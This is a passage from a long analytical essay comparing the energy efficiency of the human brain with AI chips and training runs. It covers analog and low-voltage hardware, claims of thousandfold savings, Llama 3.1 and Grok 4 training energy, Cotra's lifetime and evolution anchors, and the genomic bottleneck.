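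In 2022 Mead sketched an analog chip for a network with a trillion connections, arranged in 400 layers of 50,000 units. The multiplications would take little energy, and most of the power would go to the 20 million circuits between the layers. He estimated that such a chip could "potentially" use 10,000 times less power than a digital one that also kept all its parameters on the chip. Nobody has built the analog chip. In his lecture slides, Cauwenberghs, a bioengineer at the University of California, San Diego, gives a range of 100 to 10,000 times for the power advantage of analog circuits over digital signal processors, and adds that analog precision is limited.

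The precision is limited because a current consists of separate charge carriers, and their number fluctuates at random. If N carriers arrive on average, the typical fluctuation is √N. Distinguishing 2^b levels, which is a precision of b bits, requires N to be about 2^b times as large as the fluctuation:

N / √N = 2^b, so N = 4^b

| Precision | Carriers needed |
|---|---|
| 4 bits | 256 |
| 8 bits | about 66,000 |
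| 12 bits | about 17 million |

Each extra bit of precision quadruples the energy needed for analog computation, while going from 8 bits to 9 in a digital multiplier adds only about a quarter. In the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Cannell says digital becomes more energy-efficient than analog at around 8 bits. Most synapses seem to operate at lower precision than that, where analog uses less energy.

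Analog circuits also accumulate errors from layer to layer, whereas a digital circuit restores every signal to 0 or 1 at each step. Designers usually deal with this by converting the signals to digital form every layer or so, but the converters use energy. Transistors also vary slightly, so the same settings give different results on different analog chips.

Measured gains are much smaller than the projections. In 2023, IBM researchers described in *Nature* an analog chip that stores parameters in 35 million memory devices and multiplies with them in place. It matched ordinary software at recognizing spoken keywords. A speech transcription network of 45 million parameters, spread over five chips, came close to its accuracy in software. The chip's best sustained efficiency was 1.24e13 operations per joule, a third of what Nvidia's digital test chip achieved. Analog arithmetic alone did not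 put IBM's chip ahead, though the comparison is unfair to it because it used older manufacturing technology and held its own parameters.

Caballo Compute's *Nonlinear Silicon*, an unsigned web page, presents the same kind of IBM hardware as 500 to 2,000 times more efficient than a GPU. It puts the energy for each multiply-add at less than 0.01 picojoules in the analog array and 5 to 20 on the GPU. IBM's measurement of the whole chip, including converters and communication, works out to 0.16 picojoules, and a B200 at its ordinary 16-bit peak uses about 1. Comparing whole chips at their best rates reduces the advantage to a factor of about six.

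### Low voltage and low speed

The energy needed to charge part of a circuit is

E = ½CV²

where C is its capacitance and V the voltage. Halving the voltage saves three quarters of the energy. Dally gives about 0.5 volts for efficient digital circuits in 2023. Signals in the brain are around 0.07 volts, which by this formula would take 50 times less energy for the same capacitance.

Transistors switch more slowly at low voltage, so they leak current for longer during each operation. Nvidia's test chip ran at 1,760 megahertz on 1.05 volts and at 152 megahertz on 0.46 volts. The formula implies that the lower voltage cuts the energy per operation about fivefold, but the chip also runs nearly 12 times slower.

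For most buyers this is a bad trade. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the 2,500 watts for a Rubin GPU cost 25 cents an hour. Slowing it down to save 20 cents of that would mean buying 12 GPUs to do the work of one. The tradeoff is different for a brain, because food was scarce for most of our evolution and an animal can't rent out its spare capacity.

Running slowly does not by itself save energy per operation. *Brain Efficiency* calculates that a brain-like machine using 10 watts at 1,000 steps per second would use 10 kilowatts at a million steps per second and 10 megawatts at a billion, because each step always takes a hundredth of a joule. Running slowly helps indirectly because it permits a low voltage and produces so little heat that the circuits can fill a solid volume, which shortens the wires. A GPU has to be thin and flat so that a cooler can reach all of it.

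### Why the savings do not multiply

Multiplying the advantages together would greatly overstate the hardware gap. The product of 270 for memory, 100 for sparse activity, 9 for precision, 100 for analog arithmetic and 50 for voltage is over a billion. The actual hardware factor is about 50 at an F of 1e15, and 28,000 in the least favorable case.

Much of this is double counting. The comparison that gave 50 already assumes large batches and 8-bit numbers, and F already leaves out the silent synapses. Each saving also applies to only part of the energy. When the B200 ran Qwen 3 32B, it used 2.4 picojoules per FLOP. The 16-bit operation itself accounts for about 0.15 of that, or 6 percent. Analog arithmetic that used a hundredth as much energy as the digital operation would lower the total only to 2.25 picojoules. A large reduction requires improving everything that uses a substantial share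 of the energy.

Nvidia's test chip helps show where the remaining gap comes from. With 8-bit numbers and at its lowest voltage, it did 3.9e13 operations per joule. A Rubin GPU, counting its share of the data center's equipment, does 7e12 at its 8-bit peak, about 6 times fewer, and sustained work lowers this by another factor of 7. So about 40 of the factor of 50 is the difference between a small, slow circuit that keeps its data nearby and a fast chip running in a data center. The causes include higher voltage, longer wires, waiting for data, cooling and power conversion. None of these is a basic weakness of digital arithmetic, but a small actor can't avoid most of them with the chips on sale.

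This breakdown assumes an F of 1e15. If F were 1e17, the brain would get 5e15 FLOP per joule, more than 100 times as many as the test chip, and most of the gap would have to come from something digital circuits don't yet do.

### Claims of a thousandfold saving

Several companies say that unconventional chips will use a thousandth of the energy of today's hardware. The best known in 2026 is Unconventional AI, a startup that released an image generator called Un-0 in June. Un-0 consists of up to 16,384 oscillators that pull one another into rhythm, as pendulum clocks on a shared wall can. They start in random positions, and a small group of extra oscillators steers them toward the desired kind of image. A conventional neural network called the decoder then turns their final positions into pixels.

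Unconventional AI's oscillators exist only as a simulation on ordinary chips, according to Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient*. The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture* reports that the company has built no chip of its own, so the energy saving is a projection.

The task is also small. The model card for Unconventional's *Un-0* lists two versions, which make images of 32 by 32 and 64 by 64 pixels. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 has 256 times as many pixels as the larger of these. The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for better generators. With 4,096 oscillators, Un-0 scored 8.76 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures. Unconventional compares Un-0's results with those of early image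 generators and says conventional generators are still better, although The Next Web described the results as comparable to those of leading generators.

*Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two similar systems that scored 5.37 and 6.40 on CIFAR-10, where lower is better, against 8.86 for Un-0 in the paper's comparison. The paper also estimates the energy a possible chip would need to run the second system, which uses interacting voltages instead of oscillators.

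| What the estimate includes | Energy per image |
|---|---|
| Analog core only | 0.11 microjoules |
| Core and decoder, with the decoder on an efficient special-purpose chip | 5.9 microjoules |
| Core and decoder, with the decoder on a GPU | a few thousand microjoules or so |

Including the decoder raises the energy about 50-fold in the best case, and more than 10,000-fold if the decoder runs on a GPU. The analog core then accounts for 2 percent of the energy or less, so improving it further would save almost nothing. The core does contribute to the images, since the average score worsened from 5.41 to 10.14 when the researchers removed the oscillators and trained the decoder alone. Even the complete system on a GPU used far less energy than most of the conventional generators they tested. But they simulated only a 64-unit circuit for handwritten digits in detail, and projected the rest.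 A 4,096-unit chip would have about 4,000 times as many connections.

A weak baseline can inflate a claimed energy saving as much as a missing component can. UCLA's *Sustainable Generative AI* compares a light-based image generator with a digital model that takes 1,000 steps per image. ZME Science's *A light based AI can generate images using almost no energy* reported that the light-based generator used "millions of times less" energy than digital models. But some digital generators need only one step, and Sun and colleagues included several among their baselines. Compared with one of those, the claimed saving could shrink by a factor of up to 1,000, because that part of it comes from taking fewer steps, not from using light.

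Normal Computing, which makes chips that use random physical fluctuations to compute, words its claim more carefully, promising savings of "up to 1000×" on "targeted" tasks. The company's first chip, CN101, already works, according to ARIA (2026), a British government research funder. Normal Computing is therefore further along than Unconventional AI. But a saving on selected problems is weak evidence of similar savings for a general intelligence, which has to handle many kinds of problems.

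### Mortal computation

Digital chips use a lot of energy to make every transistor behave predictably. The same parameters therefore give the same results on any chip, so what a model has learned can outlast the machine it learned on. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, suggests giving this up to use analog hardware efficiently. In what he calls "mortal computation", each device would learn to use its own irregular components, which could then be cheap and run on very little power. What it learned would be useless on any other device and would be lost when the device failed.

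A mortal device can still pass on what it has learned if another device is trained to imitate its answers. This process, called distillation, is slower than copying and usually loses some of the knowledge. People pass on knowledge in a similar way, since no teacher can copy synapses into a student.

Analog chips don't all have this problem to the same degree. Sun and colleagues trained their systems to tolerate errors, and the scores worsened by less than 0.5 even when every stored value had about four bits of precision and random errors of around 5 percent. An analog chip that receives its parameters from outside can therefore hold a good approximate copy. But loading that copy is slow because, as Mead explains, special equipment has to adjust and recheck each connection until it reaches the right value. Even at a million connections per second, loading a trillion would take 12 days per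 chip. Hinton's limit applies most strongly to devices that learn in place, as the brain does.

For a small actor, being able to copy a trained model is probably worth more than the energy that mortal hardware would save. A group with 1,000 digital chips can train one model and load it onto all of them, or start from a model that someone else has released. It can also train the copies on different material and then combine their parameters. With 1,000 mortal devices, it would have to train or teach each one. If that took as long as a human upbringing, the electricity would cost only about $350 per device, but the twenty years would be a bigger obstacle.

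### How far chips can still improve

If digital chips could become 50 times more efficient, there would be no need for the brain's substrate. Cannell doubts that they can improve much more than that. Landauer's principle sets a minimum of about 0.02 electronvolts for erasing a bit at room temperature (an electronvolt is 1.6e-19 joules). Cannell argues that a practical computer needs about 1 electronvolt, because a switch that uses only the minimum would make too many errors. The computer must also spend a similar amount on every few nanometers of wire. This implies about 0.1 picojoules per bit per millimeter of wire, which matches Dally's figure for real chips. Cannell concludes that GPUs are within a factor of 10 to 100 of their practical limit, and that the brain is within about a factor of 10 of its own.

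*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply by a blogger called DaemonicSigil, disputes the physics. A reliable bit may need 1 electronvolt to represent it, but a machine could in principle recover nearly all of that and lose only the Landauer minimum. Moving a bit has no minimum cost at all. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. The two sides are furthest apart on multiplication. Cannell allows about 6,000 electronvolts for an 8-bit analog multiplication, while DaemonicSigil calculates that a digital one needs less than

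2 × 8 × 0.02 = 0.32 electronvolts

which is almost 20,000 times less.

Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which lose all the energy in a bit each time they erase it. Recovering that energy requires reversible computing, in which a machine avoids erasing information and can in principle run its steps backward. Hardly anyone is working on it, and it may never be practical at room temperature. He agreed that he should have said "limits for conventional computation" throughout. That seems right. Thermodynamics permits machines far more efficient than the brain, but this doesn't help a group that has to use the kinds of chips factories know how to make.

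It is less clear whether the brain is close even to the conventional limit. In the prize discussion, Yudkowsky couldn't see how it could be near any limit when every spike releases about 10,000 transmitter molecules at a synapse and drives thousands of ions through the membrane, all of which the cell then has to pump back. Cannell replied that a synapse does more than pass on one bit, since it also stores a strength, multiplies by it and adjusts it, and that analog multiplication at 8 bits needs tens of thousands of carriers. That number depends heavily on the assumed precision, and the same formula gives about 700 carriers at 4.7 bits. Cannell uses 8 bits because he argues that learning requires more precision than running a finished network, and that the most precise synapses use most of the energy. This is plausible, but it is inferred from artificial networks, not measured in the brain.

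Epoch AI estimated how efficient chips can become if they use CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all digital chips. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* adds up the minimum energy for switching transistors, moving data and leakage, and puts the limit at about 4.7e15 4-bit FLOP per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of processors in 2023. If efficiency doubled every two years, chips would take about 15 years to reach that limit.

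If F is 1e15, this limit is about 90 times the brain's 5e13 FLOP per joule, though the margin would be smaller for 8-bit numbers and for sustained work. If F is 1e17, the brain already slightly exceeds the limit. Cannell and Epoch AI therefore roughly agree about how far chips can improve, but whether chips can overtake the brain depends on F.

Estimates of such limits have been wrong before. Mead's 1990 estimate of the best possible digital technology was too pessimistic by a factor of about 1,000. Dally, who has designed many of these chips, said in 2023 that several orders of magnitude of improvement remained but that each gain was getting harder.

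Energy may not limit a small actor anyway. Cannell calculated in the prize discussion that the world's power output, which he put at about 5 terawatts, could run 250 million AGIs at 20 kilowatts each. He and Byrnes agree that chips would run out long before the world reached that number.

The table lists what each of the brain's physical advantages would be worth alone, so the factors overlap and their product has no meaning.

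| Advantage of the brain | Estimated factor | On chips one can buy now? |
|---|---|---|
| Storage at the synapse | 60 to 560 for a single copy, little for a large batch | Partly: batching gives most of the benefit to groups running many copies, and chips with only local memory hold little |
| Few neurons active at once | 100 to 1,000 against hardware that computes every zero, but F already includes it | Partly: 18 in the arithmetic of one language model that uses a few experts at a time |
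| Low precision | About 9, from 16 bits to 4 | Yes |
| Analog summing | 100 to 10,000 in projections, about 6 for a whole chip at peak rates | No, except for small or specialized tasks |
| Low voltage and slow speed | Up to 50 in theory, about 5 on a test chip | Partly: running chips slowly saves energy but takes many more of them |

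## Dividing the energy cost of learning between hardware and algorithm

In 2024 Meta trained the language model Llama 3.1 405B with about 6,000 times as much energy as a brain uses in twenty years. That ratio is calculated from power and time, so it doesn't depend on any theory of how the brain computes. It is large partly because chips use more energy per operation than the brain does, and partly because the training run did more operations, which a better learning algorithm could reduce.

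### The identity

Suppose a training run does C FLOP and its chips do e FLOP per joule. The run then uses C / e joules. A brain that runs on P watts uses P × T joules over an upbringing of T seconds. The energy gap is therefore

training energy / upbringing energy = (C / e) / (P × T)

If the brain does the equivalent of F FLOP/s, it does F × T FLOP over the upbringing and gets F / P FLOP from each joule. Multiplying the top and bottom of the energy gap by F splits it in two:

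[C / (F × T)] × [(F / P) / e] = compute factor × hardware factor

F divides the first factor and multiplies the second, so it cancels, and an error in F changes only how the total is divided.

The identity holds only if e is the efficiency the chips achieved during that run. A common mistake is to take the hardware factor from a chip's peak rating and the compute factor from a real run, which gives a product that doesn't match the energy the run used.

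### Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B is an old model by the standards of 2026, but Meta published both the computation and the chip time behind it. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens of text. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, three times as much as running, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter:

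6 × 4.05e11 × 1.56e13 = 3.8e25 FLOP

Meta gives the same total. It used up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, each rated at 700 watts. Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B*, a download page that reproduces Meta's description of the model, lists the chip time as 30.84 million GPU-hours.

30.84 million hours × 700 watts = 21.6 gigawatt-hours, or 7.8e13 joules

The chips used 7.8e13 joules, about 6,000 times the 3.5 megawatt-hours a brain uses during an upbringing. They performed 3.8e25 FLOP with that energy, or 4.9e11 FLOP per joule, which is enough to calculate the hardware and algorithm factors for any value of F.

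| F (FLOP/s) | Hardware factor | Compute factor | Energy to do an upbringing's computation on the same chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 1 | 6,000 | 3.6 MWh |
| 1e15 | 100 | 60 | 360 MWh |
| 1e17 | 10,000 | 0.6 | 36,000 MWh |

The three rows imply very different energy savings from copying the brain's learning algorithm. If F is 1e13, these chips were as efficient as a brain, and the entire gap comes from how much computation the training used. An algorithm that needed as little computation as the brain's could then train on H100s with about as much energy as an upbringing takes. If F is 1e17, Llama's training used less computation than an upbringing does, so copying the brain's algorithm exactly would increase the energy needed for training. Nearly all of the brain's advantage would be in its tissue. At 1e15, the hardware and algorithm factors are of similar size, and a brain-like algorithm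 could save about 98 percent of the energy but would still use 100 times as much as a brain.

The hardware factor of 100 is twice the 50 calculated earlier for a 2026 chip because the H100 is older, Meta trained with 16-bit numbers, and the GPUs ran well below their peak. During the main run, each GPU did 3.8e14 to 4.3e14 FLOP/s, or 38 to 43 percent of the maximum. The average over all 30.84 million hours is lower, at 3.4e14, probably because of interruptions (faulty GPUs alone caused 148) and further training after the main run. If the calculation used the H100's peak rating instead of the achieved rate, the hardware factor would be about 36 and the product 2,200, roughly a third of the real gap.

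The total of 6,000 is itself a little uncertain, because 700 watts is the most a GPU is designed to draw and excludes the rest of the data center. Epoch AI makes the necessary corrections in an estimate for another model trained on H100s, Grok 4. It assumes that GPUs average three quarters of their maximum power during training, that the other equipment multiplies this by 2.03, and that cooling and power conversion multiply it by another 1.2:

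700 × 0.75 × 2.03 × 1.2 = 1,280 watts per GPU

At that rate, training Llama took 39 gigawatt-hours, about 11,000 times as much energy as a brain uses while growing up. The correction raises the hardware factor from 100 to 190 but leaves the compute factor at 60, because cooling adds energy use without adding computation. The choice of what to include therefore changes the total about twofold, whereas the plausible values of F change each factor 10,000-fold.

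### Later training runs

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run in Epoch AI's public records, at about 5e26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million GPU-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours, as much energy as 89,000 human brains use during upbringing. These figures are less reliable than Meta's because they rest largely on vague public statements by xAI. Dividing the computation by the GPU-hours gives an average of 5.6e14 FLOP/s per GPU, two thirds more than in Meta's run, so the estimate of computation may be somewhat too high or the estimate of GPU-hours too low.

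Epoch AI has published no comparable energy estimate for a single 2026 model. Its latest general figure comes from Ostrovsky, who wrote in July 2026 that training a recent frontier model takes around 1e26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a statement from Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 1e26 FLOP, including the training that follows the main run. A reply there points out that the largest ones could have used more. An outside guess in *my picture of the present in ai* is that the biggest models of 2026 are plausibly large enough to make use of 1e27 FLOP.

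The table counts the whole data center's energy for every run and sets F at 1e15. The energy in the two 2026 rows is calculated from the sustained rate of 1e12 FLOP per joule that Sharma gives for that year's hardware.

| Training run | FLOP | Energy | Total gap | Hardware factor | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 3.8e25 | 39 GWh | 11,000 | 190 | 60 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5e26 | 310 GWh | 89,000 | 110 | 800 |
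| Typical frontier model, 2026 | 1e26 | 28 GWh | 8,000 | 50 | 160 |
| Largest models, 2026 (a guess) | 1e27 | 280 GWh | 79,000 | 50 | 1,600 |

The typical 2026 run did more than twice as much computation as Llama's, but its total gap is smaller because chips had improved. Over the longer term, though, the gap has grown. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If chips get 40 percent more efficient each year, the energy used by a frontier run grows about 3.6-fold a year.

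### Why the compute factor does not measure the algorithm alone

The compute factor also depends on how good a model the developer wanted and could pay for, so a factor of 60 does not mean that the brain's learning algorithm is 60 times better than Meta's. Meta trained three sizes of Llama 3.1 with much the same method and on about 15 trillion tokens each. The last column gives each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects, before Meta tuned it to follow instructions.

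| Model | Training FLOP | Compute factor at F = 1e15 | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 7e23 | 1 | 66.7 |
| 70 billion | 6e24 | 10 | 79.3 |
| 405 billion | 3.8e25 | 60 | 85.2 |

The smallest model used about as much computation as an upbringing, and the largest used 60 times as much, although their algorithms were nearly the same. The compute factor is therefore a poor guide to the quality of an algorithm, and this is also true when comparing developers. Anthropic said that some of the models below 1e26 FLOP had advanced the frontier of capabilities, yet these models used at most a fifth of Grok 4's computation. Frontier algorithms improved during the 2020s, but the compute factor of frontier runs rose because developers used the computation they saved for larger runs.

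The comparison also depends on how much each learner has learned. Someone who listened to speech at 200 words a minute, nonstop for twenty years, would hear about 4 billion tokens. Llama's training text was about 3,700 times as long. Half of it was general knowledge, a quarter was mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent was computer code, and 8 percent was in languages other than English. No person knows as many facts as a model trained on this text. If a fair human equivalent were a team of 60 specialists whose knowledge had almost no overlap, their upbringings together would involve as much computation as Llama's training, and the compute factor would fall to 1. But people's knowledge overlaps a lot, so counting all 60 upbringings in full would favor the model too much. There is no accepted way to decide how many upbringings to count, between 1 and 60.

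Other differences favor the brain. During an upbringing, a child learns to see, walk, handle objects and judge other people's moods, none of which Llama 3.1 405B learned to do from text. Some of this may be irrelevant to intellectual work. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes guesses that smell and other such processing take up perhaps half of the brain's computation. Leaving that half out would double the compute factor. He also thinks that people's main advantage over the language models of the time was in working out how to do tasks they didn't already know how to do. Olin-Ammentorp similarly notes that a person can use new information immediately and keep it, while a language model acquires most of its knowledge in a separate training phase. To the extent that Llama lacks these abilities, Meta's 3.8e25 FLOP did not produce what an upbringing produces, and the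 compute factor for a full AGI trained by the same method would be higher than 60. It might even be infinite, if no amount of training by that method would be enough.

Copying also complicates the comparison, because every person needs an upbringing but one training run serves every copy of the model. If 6,000 copies of Llama each did one person's work, the training energy used by the GPUs would come to the energy of one upbringing per copy. A company with millions of users can reasonably divide the energy this way, but doing so is less helpful to a small actor, which has to complete the whole run before it has even one copy.

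Finally, the figures for Llama and Grok 4 cover only the training of a single model and leave out most of the research. Ostrovsky reports that at three developers, OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs made up less than a quarter of the computation used for research and development. The rest was used for experiments, failures and models that were never released. Including all of this computation would multiply the compute factor by at least four. The energy figure for a human upbringing likewise leaves out the evolution that produced the brain and the culture it learns from, so the two omissions should be treated alike.

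### Comparisons that use the whole body

Olin-Ammentorp finds that 25 years of human life take about as much energy as training a model with 10 billion parameters. He uses 100 watts, the power of the whole body, reasoning that all of it may be involved in gathering the information a person learns from. Over 25 years that comes to 22 megawatt-hours, compared with 4.4 for the brain alone.

The energy needed to train a model depends on how much text it is trained on as well as its number of parameters. Meta's smallest Llama 3.1 has only 8 billion parameters, but training it took 1.46 million GPU-hours and about 1 gigawatt-hour, nearly 50 times the 22 megawatt-hours Olin-Ammentorp gives for 25 years of life. At the efficiency of Meta's largest run, 22 megawatt-hours would train a 10-billion-parameter model on about 640 billion tokens, 4 percent of what Meta used. His comparison is reasonable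 for a model trained on that much text, but not for every model of that size.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought the same idea to a wide audience in 2026 when he responded to criticism of AI's energy use. He said that training a human also takes a lot of energy, since it takes about twenty years of life and all the food eaten in that time. He also counted human evolution, which is a separate matter. The food supplies about 13 megawatt-hours, allowing for the smaller appetites of children. Altman is right that the human figure isn't zero, but training Llama took as much energy as 3,000 people get from food by the age of twenty, and training Grok 4 took as much as 24,000 people get.

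The comparison changes greatly if a person's energy use includes heating, transport and industry as well as food. Epoch AI notes that the United States uses 94e15 British thermal units of energy a year for 340 million people, which is 81 megawatt-hours each. Twenty years at that rate comes to 1,600 megawatt-hours, so Llama's training took as much energy as raising 24 Americans, and Grok 4's as much as raising about 190. This is a fair way to compare how much energy society uses to raise a person and to train a model. But a child doesn't learn faster when the family burns more fuel, so the comparison doesn't show how efficiently brains learn.

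### The lifetime anchor

An upbringing's computation has also served as a forecast of what training an AGI will take. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a draft report on when AI would transform the world. She considered several biological quantities, or "anchors", that might indicate how much computation the necessary training would need. Her lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does while growing up. With Carlsmith's central estimate of F and about a billion seconds, or 32 years, it comes to

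1e15 × 1e9 = 1e24 FLOP

This is slightly more than the 6.3e23 FLOP of a twenty-year upbringing only because it covers a longer period.

The lifetime anchor has failed as a forecast about known methods. Meta's 70-billion-parameter model from 2024 used six times the anchor's computation, and Grok 4 used 500 times the anchor's computation, but neither became an AGI. Cotra had expected something like this and gave the lifetime anchor only 5 percent of the weight in her forecast. Most of the rest went to anchors based on how much data artificial networks seem to need.

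These runs don't rule out an algorithm that could produce an AGI using 1e24 FLOP, and the brain is evidence that one exists if F is 1e15 or less. But they show that this much computation is not enough without the algorithm. Several companies have had that much for years, along with strong reasons to look for such an algorithm.

The conclusion is less secure if F is higher. At 1e17 FLOP/s, the lifetime anchor would be 1e26 FLOP, about the size of a typical frontier run in 2026. In that case, developers would have reached the brain's level of computation only recently, and we could infer little from earlier failures about whether their algorithms were worse than the brain's.

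### Training cost and running cost

Byrnes's ratio of 20 between the energy used in raising an engineer and in a year of the engineer's work doesn't depend on F. A brain uses about the same power whether it is learning or working, so the ratio is the number of years spent growing up. Karnofsky's ratio for AI is several hundred million, about seven orders of magnitude higher, and Byrnes says he has no great explanation for the difference beyond the fact that the algorithms are different.

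Llama provides a way to check where such a large difference could come from. Its training computation would be enough to run the model for three times as many tokens as it trained on:

3 × 1.56e13 = 4.7e13 tokens

Writing that many tokens at the speed of conversation, about 400 a minute, would take 220,000 years without a break. The training-to-running ratio is therefore 220,000 for Llama and 20 for the engineer. Byrnes understands Karnofsky's higher number to be an extrapolation from language models to a future human-level system.

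Llama's ratio is 11,000 times the engineer's, but its compute factor is only 60. The two figures are consistent because Llama is so cheap to run. At 400 tokens a minute it needs 5.4e12 FLOP/s, about half a percent of what a brain does if F is 1e15:

(220,000 / 20) × (5.4e12 / 1e15) = about 60

The ratios differ mostly because the model takes so little computation to run, rather than because it takes so much to train. If the model had to generate 185 tokens of reasoning for every token of speech, running it would take as much computation as running a brain, and its ratio would fall from 220,000 to about 1,200. A high ratio is therefore poor evidence of inefficient learning unless we also know how much computation running the model takes.

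Byrnes reports an explanation for the low human ratio from Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the consequences of advanced AI. It starts from scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and the amount of text it is trained on. Meta derived its own by training models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters on compute budgets of 6e18 to 1e22 FLOP and finding which size did best at each budget. Extrapolating to 3.8e25 FLOP gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter.

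If the brain's 1e14 synapses are its parameters and the same proportion applies, a brain should learn from about 4e15 tokens, which would take 20 million years at conversational speed. Early humans lived far too briefly for that, so natural selection favored brains that were useful after two decades. On this account, people stop training very early by the standards of language models, and the brain's low ratio of tokens to synapses reflects the shortness of human life more than any special efficiency.

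Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it is most of the explanation, partly because he believes the brain's memory is much smaller than its number of synapses suggests. His revised limit of 100 gigabytes would hold 1e11 parameters at one byte each, which reduces the ideal training time to about 20,000 years. That is a thousandth of the estimate from synapses but still a thousand times longer than an upbringing, so his objection weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out. His later view that learning requires a lot of spare capacity weakens the objection.

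His other reasons seem stronger. People's skills tend to level off after years of practice, which is odd if their brains have done only a millionth of the learning they have room for, though he admits that the evidence on aging is mixed. The scaling laws also come from transformers, the type of network used in language models, and the cortex's learning algorithm is probably different enough that there is little reason to expect the same proportions.

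Even if Shulman is right about why the ratio is low, a short life explains only why the brain had to manage with so little language, not how it does so well with it. Under Meta's scaling law, the best use of an upbringing's 6.3e23 FLOP would be to train a model with about 60 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, which would take some 9,000 years to hear. A child hears at most 4 billion tokens of speech, hundreds of times fewer. A larger transformer learns more from each token, but only up to a point, and one trained on 4 billion tokens would be poor at any size.

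## Accounting for what evolution and culture supply

A child learns to talk with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and has other people to learn from, whereas a language model starts with random parameters. Many people therefore object that an upbringing is the wrong baseline. They argue that evolution did most of the brain's training before birth, and that the twenty years at 20 watts are only the last part of that training and the part that used the least energy.

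In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) makes this objection from neuroscience. Animals learn in two nested loops, with evolution slowly adjusting the genome and each individual learning quickly from experience. Training an artificial network has to do the work of both. His main evidence is how soon after birth animals become competent. A colt can walk within hours, and a spider is born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their own.

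### Evolution's computation

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation all nervous systems have done since the first animals with neurons (TAI stands for transformative AI):

1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s × 1e16 seconds = 1e41 FLOP

The typical animal in this estimate is a nematode, a tiny worm with a few thousand synapses, and about 1e21 of them are alive at any time. The 1e16 seconds is the roughly 600 million years since neurons appeared, rounded. Today's 7 billion human brains do nearly as much computation as all the worms, but large brains did not exist for most of that time.

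The total of 1e41 FLOP equals 1.6e17 upbringings. At 1e12 FLOP per joule, chips using the 5 terawatts that Cannell gives for the world's power output would need about 600 million years to perform that much computation. Altman counted evolution when he defended AI's energy use, and the largest training runs of 2026 look tiny compared with this total. Even divided among the 8 billion people now alive, it comes to 1e31 FLOP each, about 10,000 times the 1e27 FLOP guessed for those runs.

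But the figure counts everything that nervous systems did while animals were alive, and hardly any of that was a search for better brains. A worm uses its neurons to crawl and feed, and natural selection acts only on how many offspring it leaves. Cotra points out that populations are as large as their habitats can support, which is probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Luck also strongly affects which animals survive, whereas a designer could test directly for the abilities they wanted. Gradient descent has the further advantage of calculating which way to adjust each parameter, while evolution works by trial and error.

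AlphaStar, a program that DeepMind trained to play the strategy game StarCraft, shows that other methods can need much less computation than evolution. Its training took about 1e23 FLOP, which evolution would use in a hundredth of a second at Cotra's rate. If AI needed as much computation as evolution used, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals.

The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out the environment, which anyone rerunning evolution on computers would also have to simulate. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* calculates that giving every worm the equivalent of a modest graphics card would add seven orders of magnitude, although its author doubts that the worms matter that much. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected criticisms that imply anything from almost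 no change to 1e60 FLOP, the figure for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule. Their own upper bound, based on energy instead of a count of animals, was 2e40 FLOP.

Ahuja and Schmidt also distinguish the computation evolution used from the computation people would need to get the same result with modern methods, two quantities that critics often confuse. Cotra's figure of 1e41 FLOP estimates the first. It is weak evidence about the second, and she gave it only 10 percent of the weight in her forecast.

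### What fits in a genome

The size of the genome limits how much training evolution can have passed on. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to record:

3e9 × 2 / 8 = 7.5e8 bytes, or 750 megabytes

Only part of the genome's information concerns the brain, since the genome also specifies the liver and the immune system. *Lost in translation* calls it implausible that every position in the genome matters to the brain, and notes that even if every position did, the genome would hold too little information to describe a brain.

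The genome is too small for evolution to have passed down a trained network the way Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. Zador calculates that identifying one neuron out of 1e11 takes 37 bits, so listing where 1e14 synapses connect would take 3.7e15 bits, about 600,000 times the genome's 6e9 bits. He calls this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck". Llama's parameters take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, more than 1,000 times the size of the genome.

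A genome can instead pass on rules for building a brain. A single rule, "connect to your four nearest neighbors", can wire a grid of any size. The cortex seems to repeat one basic circuit many times, so the genome may need to describe that circuit only once, along with its variations. The genome can also specify how synapses change with experience and how quickly they change at different ages. It can supply drives and reward signals too, such as hunger, pain and an interest in faces. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* proposes that evolution built many such signals, each training a different part of the cortex to learn what the animal needs.

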